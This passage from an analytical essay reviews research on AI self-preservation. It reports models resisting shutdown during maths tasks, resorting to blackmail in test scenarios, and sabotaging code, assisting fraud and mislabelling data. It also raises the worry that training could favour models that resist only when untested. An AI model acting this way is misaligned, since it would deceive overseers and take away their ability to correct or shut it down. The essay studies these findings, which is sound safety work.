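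The instrumental account explains some of the results better than imitation does. Palisade's models resisted shutdown in the middle of a dull series of maths problems, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda's complied when they had finished. Chin reports that Palisade suggests training on maths and programming is partly responsible for the resistance. Such training rewards a model mainly for reaching the right answer, so the model may learn to get round obstacles, including an instruction to stop. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude became better behaved during the equivalent stage of its training, but the two groups studied different models and different kinds of misbehaviour, so both could be right.

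### Drives without evolution

There is also a simple argument for expecting language models to have no survival drive. Animals avoid death because ancestors that avoided it left more descendants, but language models have no such ancestors. Training adjusts the numbers that determine a model's output so that its answers score better, and no model leaves descendants by avoiding shutdown.

This is a good reason not to expect anything like an animal's fear of death, and Chin agrees that none of the experiments demonstrates one. But it doesn't count against an instrumental reason to survive, which depends on an agent's goals rather than its ancestry. It also doesn't count against imitation. The people whose writing models learn from did evolve, and they wrote about wanting to live. A model could pick up the behaviour from their writing without sharing the evolutionary history that produced it.

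A different kind of selection does affect these systems, because companies choose which models to release and how to train the next ones. Kutasov and colleagues describe how the blackmail results led Anthropic to change its safety training. This pressure works against models that openly resist shutdown, but it might also favour models that resist only when nobody is testing them. Similarly, Migliarini and colleagues warn developers not to train models on their benchmark, because a lower score could hide the problem without removing its cause.

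### Newer models

Chin puts the blackmail rate of Claude models released after Opus 4 at or near zero in the original scenario. Anthropic had trained two of them, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios much like the test, some of which gave the AI a chance to save itself from shutdown. These two models also had the lowest rates of self-preservation bias in Migliarini and colleagues' study, so their low rates may result from that training and may not appear in other models without it.

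Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that training of this kind can stop the tested behavior without fixing the wider problem. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Teaching a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked as well as the best training on imitations of the test, used about one twenty-eighth of the text, and seemed to carry over better to other situations. Even so, Opus 4.5 is among the models that Potter and colleagues found protecting themselves and others.

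*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes four further failures by advanced models in simulations: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. Chin sees these as signs that the motive behind the blackmail has survived in another form. That seems doubtful, because a model that helps somebody commit fraud isn't obviously protecting itself or a goal of its own. The failures do show that a model can stop resisting shutdown in a well-known test and still act against its operators' wishes.

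Much of the evidence about self-preservation comes from models that their makers have since replaced. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning it points towards the behaviour but comes from few studies or narrow settings. None of the 19 studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same results in real use. Uuk and colleagues think researchers may never be able to get such evidence responsibly for the most dangerous behaviours, because the most realistic test would give a model a real chance to do harm.
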